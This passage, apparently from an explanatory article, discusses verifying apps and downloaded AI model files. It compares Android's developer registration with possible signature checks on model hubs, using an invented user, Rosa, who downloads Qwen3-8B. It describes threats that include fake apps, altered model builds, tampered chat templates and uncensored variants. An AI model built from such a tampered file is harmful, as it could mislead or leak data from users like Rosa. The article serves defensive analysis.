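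Google's 24-hour process still lets people install unregistered apps, so the campaign site Keep Android Open overstates the change when it claims that Google will "irrevocably" take away their right to run the software they choose. But Google could remove that option later, and even if it stays, small developers will lose some users because of the extra steps.

In an Android Authority poll, 82 percent of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are more likely than most people to install unusual apps and less likely to need protection from scams, so the poll is weak evidence of what other users want. It is also too early to tell whether the rules reduce malware, since they have applied for only about two months.

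On an Android phone, the scheme covers the app that runs an open-weight model but not the model itself. It should make publishing a fake DeepSeek app riskier, but a registered app can still download an altered build.

A model hub could check uploaders in a similar way, but volunteers would lose much more than they do on Android. Registered apps already account for nearly all Android installs, but volunteers make most of the compressed models that people run at home. If unverified uploaders left, many builds small enough for a home computer would disappear with them.

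### One download, today and with automatic checks

Rosa, an invented example, is a retired teacher who wants help writing letters about her health without sending the details to a company. She has a Windows laptop, and a friend has recommended Qwen. The right-hand column assumes that Alibaba signs its compressed build of Qwen3-8B and that her app has Alibaba's key for checking the signature.

| Step | Today | With automatic checks |
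|---|---|---|
| Finding an app | Rosa searches the web and may click on an advertisement for a fake | The same |
| Installing it | Windows scans the installer and may warn her | The same |
| Choosing a build | She sees several builds of Qwen3-8B and picks the one with the most downloads | The app puts Alibaba's build first |
| Downloading it | The app may check for damage, but not whether Alibaba approved the file | The app checks the file against Alibaba's signature |
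| Asking a question | The app uses whatever chat template is in the file | The app uses the template that Alibaba signed |

If nothing is wrong, Rosa notices almost no difference and never sees the word "signature".

Today, if an intruder at the hub replaced the file, Rosa would probably start using the altered model. With automatic checks, her app would reject it and fetch a signed copy from somewhere else. If it couldn't find one, it would show her a short message explaining that the file wasn't the one Alibaba had approved.

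This would require Alibaba to sign its compressed builds, the hub to store the signatures, and the app's makers to check them. Few models are signed and no app checks signatures, so neither developers nor app makers have much reason to go first. Hugging Face could help with both signing and checking, since it runs the largest hub and employs the llama.cpp team.

None of this would protect Rosa from a fake app. At that point, a link from her friend to the real developer's website would help her more than any signature on the model.

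Rosa might later want an uncensored build because Qwen refuses some of her medical questions. Alibaba wouldn't have signed that version. The app could name the person who changed it, explain that Alibaba hasn't approved the changes, and run it without access to the internet or her other files. Those limits could keep the model from sending her letters to a stranger, but she would still have to judge whether its medical advice was any good.
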